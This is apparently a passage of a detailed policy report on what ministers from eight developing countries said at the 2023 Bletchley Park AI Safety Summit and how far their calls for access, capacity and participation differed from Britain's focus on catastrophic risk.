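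At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Uy said it was crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit*. These were the official themes of that meeting, so his words cannot be taken as evidence of his views at the time of Bletchley.

Batapa-Sigue (2025) wrote in *AI Governance with Purpose* that the Philippines had helped to define "the contours of global AI safety frameworks" at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. She was describing her own period in office and gave no example from Bletchley. She did name a Filipino contributor to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Dominic Vincent Ligot of CirroLytix, but he contributed after the Bletchley summit.

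### No known remarks from Brazil or Chile

No Brazilian delegate has been identified, and no remarks by one have been found. The same is true of Chile, which was not on the British attendee list but probably sent someone.

The roundtables were closed and their summaries name no speakers, so a delegate's words became public mainly if someone at home released them, as Patria's ministry did. The lack of published remarks therefore does not show what either country thought. A Brazilian delegate, for example, could have demanded technology transfer, defended the host's focus on catastrophic risk or said nothing.

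Later statements by Brazil and Chile do not show what their delegates said at Bletchley. Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI left without controls "in the hands of a few actors" could seriously harm democracies. He asked for a governance process with adequate representation of developing countries, O Mundo Diplomático reported. The Paris summit took place 15 months after Bletchley and had a different host and a broader agenda. Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said its participation in the British, Korean and French summits showed its support for ethical and responsible AI, but did not describe anything its delegate had said at Bletchley.

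### The Santiago Declaration

The best evidence of what Brazil and Chile wanted at the time comes from a meeting of ministers and officials from Latin America and the Caribbean in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's science ministry organised it with UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023).

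Twenty states signed the resulting declaration, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and small island countries such as Saint Lucia. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations. She wanted the region to act as a bloc in global discussions of AI, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, takes UNESCO's Recommendation as its main reference and builds on human rights law. It warns that AI could deepen discrimination and inequality within and between countries. It does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or the coming British summit. The table compares the declaration with the host's agenda for Bletchley on four subjects.

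| Subject | Santiago Declaration | Host's agenda for Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Monitor AI's effects on workers and consider how to protect them | Left mass automation mainly to other forums |
| Computing power | Promote the sharing of infrastructure and computing capacity | Not in the five objectives |
| Decision-making | Coordinate regional positions, with a view to autonomy and independence | International collaboration on frontier AI safety |
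| Frontier risk | Not mentioned | Main subject |

The Santiago signatories called it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers and to consider protection where it was justified. They were especially worried about unemployment among young and vulnerable people.

In the clause on computing power, the signatories called it "advisable" for governments to share data centres, but offered no money to do so. With a shared centre, a university in Paraguay could book time on machines in Brazil. The centre would probably still be too small to train a frontier model, but it could be enough for smaller models suited to the region's languages and public services.

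More broadly, the signatories wanted their countries to have autonomy in deciding how AI is developed and used in the region. They also objected to a division of labour in which Latin Americans supply only raw data or "manual annotations with low added value". Annotation means labelling examples, such as marking pedestrians in thousands of street photographs, so that a model can learn from them. The work is often poorly paid, and the companies that build the models keep most of the profit. The signatories wanted the region's people to take part in research and development instead. None of the host's five objectives addressed this.

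A government could support both agendas without contradicting itself. The Santiago signatories included safety and human oversight of AI among their principles. They also wrote that many scenarios were "still unthought of" and that states should anticipate them with the best available evidence. This resembles the host's argument about unpredictable advances, although the signatories were thinking mainly of new rights and laws.

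The 20 signatories were blunter about who takes part, writing that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the bodies that govern technology worldwide. They based this on a report by the UN secretary-general, not on the British guest list, though the list fitted the complaint well. Only two of them, Brazil and Chile, later endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

The Santiago Declaration was also more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about next steps. Its signatories approved a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They chose Chile to lead the group, asked for a first meeting in the first half of 2024 and promised that each country would name a contact. They did not give the group a budget, and only agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF for two more years of support.

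None of this shows what the Brazilian and Chilean delegates said at Bletchley. Twenty governments as different as those of Cuba and Costa Rica had to accept the Santiago Declaration, so it may leave out what mattered most to any one of them. It is better evidence of Chile's position than of Brazil's, because Chile's minister led the negotiations. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government named the declaration but did not describe its contents.

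## What Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda said

Of the three African ministers, only Nigeria's Bosun Tijani is known to have given a speech at Bletchley, and the press quoted only a few sentences of it. Rwanda's Paula Ingabire attended, but her only known statement from that week is in a British press release about aid. The same release contains the only known statement by Kenya's minister, Eliud Owalo, who may not have been at the summit.

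### Who was at Bletchley in person

The best evidence for Ingabire's presence is Condia's photograph of her and Tijani. Akerele-Ogunsiji's *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence* also includes a picture of her, but it is weaker evidence because the pictures there may not all be from the summit. The references include an agency photograph of the AI researcher Yann LeCun taken in Washington that September.

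No report or photograph shows Owalo at Bletchley. The only Kenyan linked to the summit by name is Philip Thigo, the member of the UN's advisory body on AI who appears in Akerele-Ogunsiji's pictures. By February 2024 he was also advising the Kenyan government, according to the World Governments Summit's conference programme, *Philip Thigo*. If he was at Bletchley, he may have represented the UN, Kenya or both.

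Thigo later became Kenya's special envoy on technology and represented the country when it joined the network of AI safety institutes (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). There are no known remarks by him at Bletchley.

### Tijani's speech

*Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* (Quenum, 2023) gives the longest version of Tijani's speech. Tijani said that the growing use of digital technologies was transforming the world, and that AI offered his generation "a historical opportunity to create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence" for global development. He added that people must remain conscious of the need to develop AI safely, ethically and inclusively.

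Tijani was talking about access to knowledge, which requires less than access to the technology behind it. A farmer near Kano might photograph a diseased maize leaf and ask an AI service in Hausa how to treat it. She would need a phone, a connection and a model that worked well in her language. A Nigerian company building this service would also need data, computing power and engineers, none of which Tijani asked for in the quoted sentences.

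He named no danger, so his call for safe AI could cover anything from biased software to loss of human control. But Quenum marked an omission in the quotation just before the sentence on AI, and Tijani may have been more specific in an unpublished part of the speech.

Tijani almost certainly spoke on 1 November, since most of the next day took place behind closed doors. The first day had two plenaries, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a British newsletter that collected films, transcripts and documents from the summit. Donelan began the opening plenary and King Charles ended it. In the closing plenary, people spoke from both the stage and the audience. Tijani more likely spoke at the opening, where Schaake remembers a Nigerian minister, but he could have spoken from the floor later in the day.

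### Tijani's comments on British aid

On 1 November the UK announced AI for Development, its aid programme for AI in Africa, in *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (UK government, 2023). All three African ministers contributed comments. Tijani said that AI could help people acquire knowledge faster and so deal with pressing social and economic problems. He said policymakers had a duty to ensure that Nigeria could take part and "mainstream value creation from AI", which presumably means that Nigerians should earn money from AI as well as use it. He also called it essential to work with "long-standing allies" to deepen the country's capacity and knowledge.

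These words were probably a written comment that several organisations shared, though he may also have said them at the summit. TheCable's *ICYMI*, based on a Nigerian ministry statement of 2 November, introduces them with "speaking at the summit", but they had been in the British press release the day before. Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration*, based on a statement from the British Deputy High Commission, also quotes them. IDRC, the Canadian government's research funder for developing countries, used part of the comment in *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development*.

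Tijani added in the Nigerian ministry's longer version that the British programme would support his government's new AI research scheme and build capacity as part of a long-term effort to use AI for economic prosperity.

According to Ripples Nigeria's *Nigeria, 28 other nations sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on safe use of AI*, Tijani told the summit that Nigeria, as "a nation of innovators and entrepreneurs", urgently needed to explore AI and use it for the good of humanity. He then thanked the UK for including Nigeria in the aid programme, which he said would help with research and "inclusive datasets". Condia linked the remark about innovators to the launch of the research scheme in October. But the longer statement very probably dates from the week of the summit, because in it he thanked the UK for a newly announced programme and referred to the scheme's launch as past.

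An inclusive dataset covers people whom most training data leaves out. A speech model trained mainly on recordings from Britain and the United States may transcribe Nigerian English inaccurately and fail completely in Igbo. Recording and transcribing thousands of Nigerian speakers would improve it and cost far less than training a frontier model.

### Nigeria's plans and the British warnings

Nigeria had no national AI strategy at the time of the summit, but in October Tijani had released a draft blueprint for his ministry's next four years, which The Guardian Nigeria described in *Nigeria, UK, China in global effort to avoid catastrophic AI harm*. He wanted AI to create about 50,000 jobs by 2030 and called for a national strategy that would make Nigeria one of the world's top ten places for training AI models and for AI talent. He also wanted the country to lead the world in making datasets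 more inclusive, and to rise from 96th to the top 50 in AI readiness by 2030. The readiness measures included computing power, skills, data, ethics and governance.

Nigeria's funding was much smaller than its ambitions. According to Condia, the research scheme offered 45 start-ups and researchers grants worth ₦5 million. If each received that amount, the scheme cost ₦225 million, or roughly $300,000 at the official exchange rate. This helps to explain why Tijani talked so much in public about foreign support for research and data. Nigeria also had no strategy yet. Tijani had announced in August that he would produce one, continuing work his predecessor had started.

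A few weeks before the summit, Kumar Iyer, a director-general at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, told young innovators at a conference in Lagos that AI had made terrorists better at building weapons and launching cyber-attacks. He also announced plans to work with Nigeria on AI safety and security, according to Nairametrics' *UK to partner with Nigeria on AI safety security risks* (2023). Tijani is not known to have responded to the warning about terrorism.

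Nigerian newspapers also took much of their coverage of frontier risk from British statements. Ripples Nigeria, Daily Trust and Nairametrics all reproduced the UK's description of the Declaration, including its passage on catastrophic harm. The Guardian Nigeria put "catastrophic AI harm" in its headline. Tijani did not use the word "catastrophic" in any known quotation from that week, though a reader could easily have taken this for the Nigerian government's own message.

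### Ingabire and Rwanda's AI policy

Ingabire made the fullest argument of the three in the British press release. She said Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked the capacity for local production and "value addition", turning raw materials or imported parts into something more valuable. She welcomed the aid programme because it would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers" of AI. She said Rwanda would be a "proof of concept hub", where Africans could try out new products for the rest of the continent.

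For example, a start-up could test software for reading chest X-rays in Kigali's hospitals, correct its mistakes and then sell it in Uganda and Tanzania. The profits and much of the expertise would stay in the region. The start-up might still depend on an American company for its computing power and the underlying model, so a country can produce AI products without being independent.

Her comment on the aid programme was in line with the national AI policy Rwanda had adopted in April 2023. According to Condia, the policy mainly covers AI literacy, infrastructure, data, the use of AI in government and business, and ethics. In a separate comment on the policy, Ingabire said Rwanda was positioning itself as Africa's leading destination for "experimenting with and developing trustworthy AI technologies".

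Others had shown some early signs of taking this ambition seriously. InstaDeep, the AI company whose chief executive went to Bletchley, had chosen Rwanda as its African centre for AI research. Rwanda had also hosted the first ICLR, a leading academic conference on machine learning, to be held in Africa.

According to Condia, Rwanda set aside about $76.5 million to carry out its policy over five years, or about $15 million a year. That was far too little to compete with frontier developers, but enough to train specialists, collect data and adapt existing models.

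Ingabire did not mention any danger from AI in her comment on the aid programme. In January 2024 she said a planned AI summit in Africa would seek agreement among the continent's countries on "common risks, barriers, and opportunities", according to ITWeb Africa's *Rwanda advocates for AI governance* (2024). On a later panel, a moderator recalled the discussion of risk at Bletchley and asked her whether a global compact on AI was possible. She thought it was, provided it reflected different cultural and linguistic contexts, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. Neither remark shows what she said at the 2023 summit.

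### Owalo and Kenya's existing law

In a two-sentence comment, Owalo said the coalition behind the aid programme would open up opportunities, broaden preparedness for risks and ensure developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution". He did not say which risks or who would prepare for them. The UK government and IDRC both misspelt his surname as "Owallo", another sign that the funders shared prepared comments.

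Kenya had neither a national AI strategy nor specific rules for AI. Condia reported that the country relied on existing laws such as the Data Protection Act of 2019. Even so, a few months before the summit the government stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes, from signing up new users while it investigated privacy and security concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Worldcoin as a separate venture, though Condia calls it an OpenAI project.

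Data protection law was useful against Worldcoin because the company was collecting sensitive information about Kenyans. It would be much less useful against a model that helped someone make a weapon, since the model might do so without using any Kenyan's personal data. In Condia's article, Bulelani Jili, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, argued that Kenya needed a carefully planned and inclusive approach to AI, supported by suitable laws.

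Owalo did not mention Worldcoin or data protection in his comment. Kenya's experience may have influenced what its delegate said in the closed meetings, but there is no evidence of this.

### The ministers' remarks by subject

The table covers only the three ministers' known remarks from the week of the summit. "Empty" means no remark on the subject is known.

| Subject | Tijani, Nigeria | Owalo, Kenya | Ingabire, Rwanda |
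|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Empty, apart from a general call for safe and ethical AI | Empty, apart from "risks preparedness" in general | Empty |
| Access | Wide access to knowledge through AI; inclusive datasets | Developing countries should not be left behind | African countries should produce AI as well as use it |
| Capacity building | Research, skills and knowledge, with help from allies | Better preparedness for risks, without details | Stronger capacity for local production |
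| DPI | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The empty entries on frontier risk are weak evidence of what the ministers thought. The UK published their comments in an aid announcement, where ministers would naturally talk about development. The announcement didn't mention DPI either. Tijani's speech is a better guide to his priorities because he gave it at a summit on safety, but only a few sentences of it are public. None of the three ministers is known to have given an interview at Bletchley that might fill these gaps.

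### A Nigerian guest's account

Akerele-Ogunsiji, who attended as a civil society guest, wrote up her notes in November 2023 as lessons for Nigeria and the rest of Africa. The most valuable parts cover what she said at two roundtables, which she knew first-hand.

In the roundtable on society, she warned that misuse of frontier AI threatens less equipped countries more. None of the three ministers is known to have raised this danger. For instance, a criminal group could use the same model to write fraudulent emails to hospitals in London and Lagos, but a hospital with no security staff would probably take longer to notice the attack. On this view, building skills in poorer countries is also a safety measure.

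In the roundtable on national policy, she called for public scrutiny, arguing that a technology endangers society if most of the people it is meant to benefit have no part in shaping it. The ministers' known remarks include calls for inclusion, but not for this kind of public scrutiny.

Her descriptions of what other people said are less reliable. She cites the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs’ summaries, 1 November* (2023), so her account of a roundtable cannot independently confirm the official one. She also cites a LinkedIn post by Tijani about his engagements that week, and much of her paragraph on him closely follows the statement in Ripples Nigeria. She adds that he stressed the need for infrastructure and for policies that would help AI grow in Africa, but she does not say when or where he did so. He may well have said this, since computing power was one of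 the measures in his blueprint.

She also reported that Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, suggested countries review one another's work on AI and adapt systems that already work elsewhere, rather than each starting from scratch. This could save a country like Nigeria a good deal of money, provided the system's owner agreed and someone checked that the system worked with local languages and data.

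Akerele-Ogunsiji strongly favoured openly released AI models. In an exchange on X, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with her that open-source platforms were "particularly crucial for developing countries". Meta had a commercial interest in the question because it released models openly. Akerele-Ogunsiji also quoted Deborah Raji, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, who argued that open models were compatible with guardrails and caution. Raji's argument does not fully address the concern at Bletchley that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release, because users can remove many safeguards from a downloaded copy. None of the three ministers is known to have taken a position on open models that week.

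In her recommendations, Akerele-Ogunsiji asked for data centres, cloud services and fast internet, as well as training in AI ethics for scientists and engineers. She wanted ordinary people to learn enough about AI to question its decisions. She also called for ways to hold both developers and users responsible when their systems harm people.

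## How far the ministers departed from Britain's focus on catastrophic risk

In their known remarks, no minister from the eight states rejected Britain's claim that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Five of them added subjects to Britain's agenda, and two of them may have thought those subjects more important than catastrophic risk. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, challenged Britain's focus on that risk more openly than any of these ministers.

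The statements differ in length and purpose, so a fair comparison needs the same questions for each. Did the minister:

1. name frontier AI or catastrophic harm as a danger?
2. name harms that AI was already causing?
3. ask for access to AI or for capacity building?
4. mention digital public infrastructure (DPI) or public services?
5. object to the way the host ran the summit?

The answers come from remarks that ministers made at the summit, or that governments and newspapers published that week.

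A minister could depart from Britain's focus on catastrophic risk to three degrees. The mildest is to add a topic, for example by saying that poorer countries also need computing power. A minister who does this can still support everything Britain proposed. A larger departure is to put another topic first, for instance by arguing that governments should deal with job losses before they worry about rogue AI, which would mean spending the time and money elsewhere. The largest is to deny that AI poses a catastrophic risk, which leaves little reason to hold such a summit.

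### Indonesia, question by question

Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister, left the fullest record and touched on all five questions. He addressed frontier risk in part. He said that AI could threaten humanity, and his ministry's magazine reported that he described unpredictable advances as a source of critical threats. Both statements are close to Britain's language. But the threats he listed, as ANTARA (2023) reported, included biased algorithms, deepfakes, phishing and job losses, none of which requires a frontier model.

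The same list clearly includes present harms, and he raised access by asking for technology transfer and a narrower digital divide. He described Indonesian plans to use AI in health and other public services, but did not mention DPI in any known remark. He also politely objected to the procedure, proposing that all countries be invited to discuss how communiqués are written.

Patria clearly raised topics beyond Britain's, but it is harder to say whether he gave them priority. According to ANTARA, his three recommendations were help for AI in developing countries, a larger summit, and respect for differences between countries. None of them concerned frontier models, which suggests that development mattered more to him. But he did not say that governments should deal with it before Britain's concerns, and his ministry's press office may have chosen the order of his points.

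He did not deny Britain's claim. He expected the summit to encourage cooperation, and said Indonesia was ready to help organise it. He also wanted the summit to grow into a global platform, which suggests he thought the subject was real.

### The eight states compared

In the table, "not mentioned" means the minister's known remarks leave the subject out. "No record" means there are no known remarks from the summit, or none reliable enough to judge by.

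| State | Frontier or catastrophic risk | Present harms | Access or capacity | DPI or public services | Objection to procedure | Degree of departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Only in the title of a session | Yes | No request | Public services | Not mentioned | Added topics, perhaps put them first |
| Indonesia | In part | Yes | Yes | Public services | Yes | Added topics, perhaps put them first |
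| Nigeria | General call for safety | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Added topics |
| Kenya | "Risks" in general | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Added topics |
| Rwanda | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Added topics |
| Philippines | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record | Unknown |
| Brazil | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record | Unknown |
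| Chile | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record | Unknown |

The ministers most often added access and capacity to Britain's agenda. Four of the five whose remarks are known asked for these or welcomed help with them. Only India and Indonesia named specific present harms, and nobody mentioned digital public infrastructure. None of the five described the kind of catastrophe Britain had in mind, such as an engineered epidemic.

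The table's entry for India on frontier risk comes from the government website IndiaAI, which reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar took part in a session on building a shared understanding of those risks, but not what he thought of them. The table omits the Philippines' statement of 17 October, which an undersecretary made in Manila two weeks before the summit. She spoke of guarding against misuse, so including the statement might make the Philippines look closer to Britain's position.

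### Why silence on catastrophe proves little

The African entries depend heavily on one document, the UK government press release about AI aid for Africa. The other quotes in it help to test whether a speaker who left out catastrophic risk was departing from Britain's focus. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, wrote about new medical treatments and food insecurity and left out catastrophic risk, although his government had made it the summit's main subject. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, referred only to using AI "safely and responsibly", although he chaired the roundtable on misuse that same day, which covered risks including biological weapons.

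Nobody would conclude from this that Cleverly or Champagne doubted the danger, and the African ministers' silence in the same release proves no more.

The Nigerian report *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI*, from Arise News, made Bosun Tijani's views seem closer to Britain's than his words justified. It printed his comment from the press release on aid among the reactions to the Declaration, below the sentence on catastrophic harm.

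India's best-known news agencies reported Chandrasekhar's plenary remarks differently, and PTI's version is longer than the others. In that version, printed in Daily Excelsior as *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, he said India was clear about the need to mitigate "all of the other downsides" of AI. The ANI version in ThePrint omits the word "downsides", which makes the sentence hard to understand and leaves out his acknowledgement of danger. Like IANS, PTI also reports that he asked for greater accountability "of platforms", which nearly settles the earlier doubt about whether he meant platforms or their users.

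There is no public record of who said what in most of the discussions. Reporters travelling with Harris heard Sunak's remarks at the start of the leaders' plenary on 2 November, but the rest was closed to the press, according to a pool report archived by The American Presidency Project (2023). A minister could have contradicted the host in a roundtable on either day without the public knowing.

### Did India put other topics first?

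The case that a minister did more than add topics to Britain's agenda is strongest for India and Indonesia. India's minister, Chandrasekhar, presented AI first as a source of growth. According to the PTI report, he said that India's digital economy had risen from about 4.5% of GDP to about 11%, with a target of 20% by 2025-26, and called it "real bread and butter" for the country. When he turned to dangers, he discussed the harm that online platforms do to their users.

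He also spoke of the downsides of AI "and, indeed, any emerging technology", and wanted one set of rules for platforms, whether the harm came from AI or from the internet in general. He was implicitly disagreeing with Sunak, who had justified a special summit on the grounds that the most advanced models might soon do things no earlier technology could. If AI is just another emerging technology, governments can mostly apply what they have learnt from social media, and testing frontier models becomes less urgent.

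Still, he did not draw that conclusion himself, and he was due to join the roundtable on misuse later that day. He sounded more critical afterwards, when The Morung Express and Storyboard18 reported him as saying that he had warned the summit against demonising technology. If he did say so at the time, India openly put AI's promise ahead of its dangers. No report from the two days of the summit confirms that he did, so the table entry is only "perhaps".

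### Why nobody denied the claim

All eight states agreed to the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm, but its loose wording makes this weak evidence of what their ministers believed.

Their agreement helps explain why no minister publicly denied catastrophic risk. The UK published the Declaration on the first day, so a minister who then dismissed the risk would have contradicted a text that his own government had just approved. Any sceptics among the ministers had a good reason to talk about other things.

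In the Chair's Summary, the UK government reported that participants accepted that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing", but held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Some suggested that wider harms to society might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The UK also noted a call to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The summary names no speakers, so these views could have come from developing countries, richer countries or civil society groups.

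### Harris, van Huffelen and Wu

If only developing countries were concerned about present harms, ministers from elsewhere should have kept closer to Britain's focus on catastrophic risk. The remarks of Harris, the Dutch digital minister Alexandra van Huffelen, and China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, allow a comparison.

Harris (2023) delivered *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* at the American embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, while the summit was in session at Bletchley. She said that the threats of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons were profound "without question" and demanded global action, but she also applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals and to democracy. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked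 the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals and communities. By the three degrees used here, she added topics without denying the host's claim, but she did so by redefining "AI safety", the summit's central term. No minister from the eight states did that in any known remark. She could also be blunt because the United States had most of the leading AI companies and the summit would have meant much less without it.

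Van Huffelen went further than most on regulation. She told reporters that the first day had convinced her "we need to regulate as fast as we can", according to Computer Weekly. She compared companies describing their own safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She expected AI to change workplaces and healthcare, and wanted future summits to include trade unions, workers, "ordinary people" and more people from the Global South. Her criticism of the guest list was at least as direct as Patria's, and her view of legal accountability was closer to Chandrasekhar's than to her British host's.

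China is a different sort of comparison because it is a middle-income country with its own frontier AI companies. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Wu asking governments to "increase the representation and voice of developing countries" in AI governance and to make AI technology available under open-source terms. According to press reports, he also spoke of countries' equal right to develop AI. These requests resemble Indonesia's, though Patria asked for technology to be transferred and Wu asked for it to be released openly.

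Wu also accepted Britain's focus on risk, and called for countries to work together on the possible unintended harms of frontier models (Hall and Ray, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*). Gale and Xing (2023) report in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, published by the state-owned China Daily, that he asked for stronger risk management and a greater say for the Global South in the same speech. He combined frontier risk and access more explicitly than any of the other seven ministers.

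Chinese participants stressed different things. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, asked whether open source could continue for very large models, since it would leave powerful and uncertain systems "open to everyone".

North and South shared a concern about present harms, which Harris and van Huffelen stressed as much as Chandrasekhar and Patria did. The two groups differed on access to AI. Harris spoke of sharing AI's benefits fairly, and van Huffelen feared that generative AI would widen global divides, but the requests for technology, skills and local production came from Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and China. Access was the Southern ministers' most distinctive demand, and it had little to do with whether catastrophic risk was real.

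### The critics' case

In a London School of Economics blog post the week of the summit, Cambridge researcher Sebastián Lehuedé criticised the agenda and the guest list. He argued that the small number of countries invited showed the UK had never aimed at representation. He also thought that hypothetical disasters meant little to countries where AI was already doing social and environmental damage.

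Lehuedé drew his examples from AI's supply chain. In Cerrillos, a working-class district of Chile's capital, residents were fighting a planned Google data centre expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. In Kenya, workers who labelled data for training AI earned less than two dollars an hour and had to look at distressing material. The summit's published programme included a roundtable on AI's effects on society, so Lehuedé overstated his case when he wrote that the summit would deal only with misuse and loss of control. But he was right that the agenda had no separate item on water, mining or data labelling.

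None of the ministers' known remarks mention these subjects either, even though Chile and Kenya were among the eight states. Governments that want foreign investment in data centres and outsourced work may be reluctant to complain about them at an international summit. Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian computer scientist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did raise the treatment of data labellers and content moderators when she opened one of the morning roundtables at Bletchley. She recalled this in Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), the transcript of an event on 13 November. Much of the labelling and moderation work takes place in the Global South, and she compared it to colonial extraction.

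Hall and Ray called the summit remarkable for including governments from low- and middle-income countries, but found representation of the Global South outside governments "middling at best", which they blamed partly on short notice. Guests from outside government were invited a month or less before the summit, while a British visa took three weeks on average. A guest who needed a visa and was invited in early October would have had only a few days to find money for the trip before applying.

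They also suggested that Britain's agenda had attracted so many governments because 27 countries may agree more easily on vague long-term dangers than on copyright or election disinformation, where their interests conflict.

Much of the criticism came from inside the UK. The British campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress helped to organise an open letter in which more than 100 signatories asked for a place for communities, civil society and workers. A British trade unionist and an Indonesian digital minister could both object that the UK had consulted too few people, but disagree about who it had left out.

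### The British replies

Cleverly answered the complaint about the guest list in an AFP video, which The Manila Times published as *UK foreign secretary applauds diversity at global AI Summit*. He said he was proud of a "real diversity of voices" that included the United States, China, the EU and "a number of voices from the developing world". His description was accurate, but it did not address the critics' objection to the agenda.

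Okolo, interviewing Donelan at the Brookings event, asked whether existential risk had overshadowed present dangers such as discrimination and election disinformation. Donelan replied that the summit had concentrated on frontier AI because the OECD, the G7, the UN and others had not, and called this "the missing piece of the puzzle". She added that the summit had also looked at societal harms, and that she had led the discussion of elections.

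This was much the same argument the UK had made in September for leaving wider risks to other forums, and it still offered little to countries with few seats in those forums. Donelan's claim that the discussions went beyond frontier AI has some independent support. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil society group represented at Bletchley, said that invited organisations had publicly criticised the framing as too narrow but were then "pleasantly surprised" that people at the summit acknowledged current problems. She still thought participants had looked too much to technical solutions.

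Asked about "lesser-heard voices", Donelan said that the summit "wasn't a closed environment". She pointed to the published objectives and summaries, attendees from every continent, small companies with about five employees, and consultations held beforehand. This overstated the summit's openness, because the UK had kept reporters out of the roundtables and removed speakers' names from the summaries. She also said that Rwanda and other African countries had "a lot to say" and that she had spoken to them "offline". A photograph in World Politics Review's *Africa Sees AI as a Tool for Economic Development* shows Donelan greeting Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, at Bletchley on 1 November, which confirms that Ingabire attended. What the two discussed in private is unknown.

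British officials also played down Harris's challenge. They told Reuters, in a report carried by the newspaper Eastern Eye, that they wanted more voices in the debate. A source in the technology department said it was not necessarily a bad thing that the Americans had announced so many policies during the summit, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

### Later research on safety and the Global South

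Researchers from the Global South have since disagreed about AI safety as much as the ministers' critics and hosts did. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a discussion held 15 months after the summit, five researchers gave views of the subject from different regions. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking for Oceania, said that the AI safety movement had failed because it chased undefined futures and ignored present damage, such as data centres' use of water and power. He put other topics first far more openly than any minister did at Bletchley.

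Two other speakers were much closer to Britain's position. Grace Chege, of the ILINA Program, defined AI safety as work to prevent harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow with the technology. Jam Kraprayoon wanted the US, the UK and the EU to cooperate with Southeast Asia because frontier AI could strengthen criminal hackers in a region where scam centres already employ hundreds of thousands of people. A third speaker, Maia Levy Daniel, said that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish had no perfect translation of the term.

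Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, questions whether safety and development compete. She observes that the language of the AI summits has shifted as advocates of regulation and advocates of faster innovation have pushed for different priorities. She argues that spending on safety makes lasting innovation possible in emerging economies. A Kenyan team able to test a chatbot in Swahili before a bank adopts it would protect the bank's customers and help local companies build better products. On this view, a minister who asked for capacity at Bletchley was asking for something Britain's own agenda required.

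## Whether the requests for access, capacity and wider participation were met

Ministers from the eight states had asked for skills, technology and a larger part in decisions about AI. At Bletchley, the UK announced an aid programme and governments commissioned a scientific report. Some later developments, such as India's public stock of AI chips and the UN's dialogue on AI governance, had separate origins.

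### Who paid for AI for Development

The UK government promised £38 million over five years towards the £80 million AI for Development (AI4D) programme. *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development in world’s poorest countries*, a Malawian news report by Mlanjira, lists £20.5 million from the Canadian funder IDRC and £24.7 million from the Gates Foundation. These three sums already total £83.2 million, and the report gives no figure for the United States, which the UK also named as a funder.

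Not all of this money was new. The Gates Foundation had announced its share in Senegal in October, before the summit. The Canadian contribution may also have been smaller than it looked. The Global Health Network puts IDRC's share of its partnership with the UK at C$11.2 million (roughly £6.5 million), and the higher figure may include existing Canadian projects.

The programme was older than the summit. IDRC and Sweden's aid agency had started AI4D Africa in 2020 with C$20 million, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, and had already helped to set up three university laboratories. The UK published the plan for the larger programme on the first day at Bletchley, with the African ministers' comments attached, so nothing they said in the meetings could have prompted it. The UK used the summit to join the programme and make it much bigger.

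The AI4D programme has since grown. The UK and Canada announced another £20 million in 2024 to extend it to Asia and the Pacific, according to its website. By April 2025 the British commitment stood at £53 million, with an end date of March 2029, according to *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) gives the total in February 2026 as £58 million.

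### What the programme has funded

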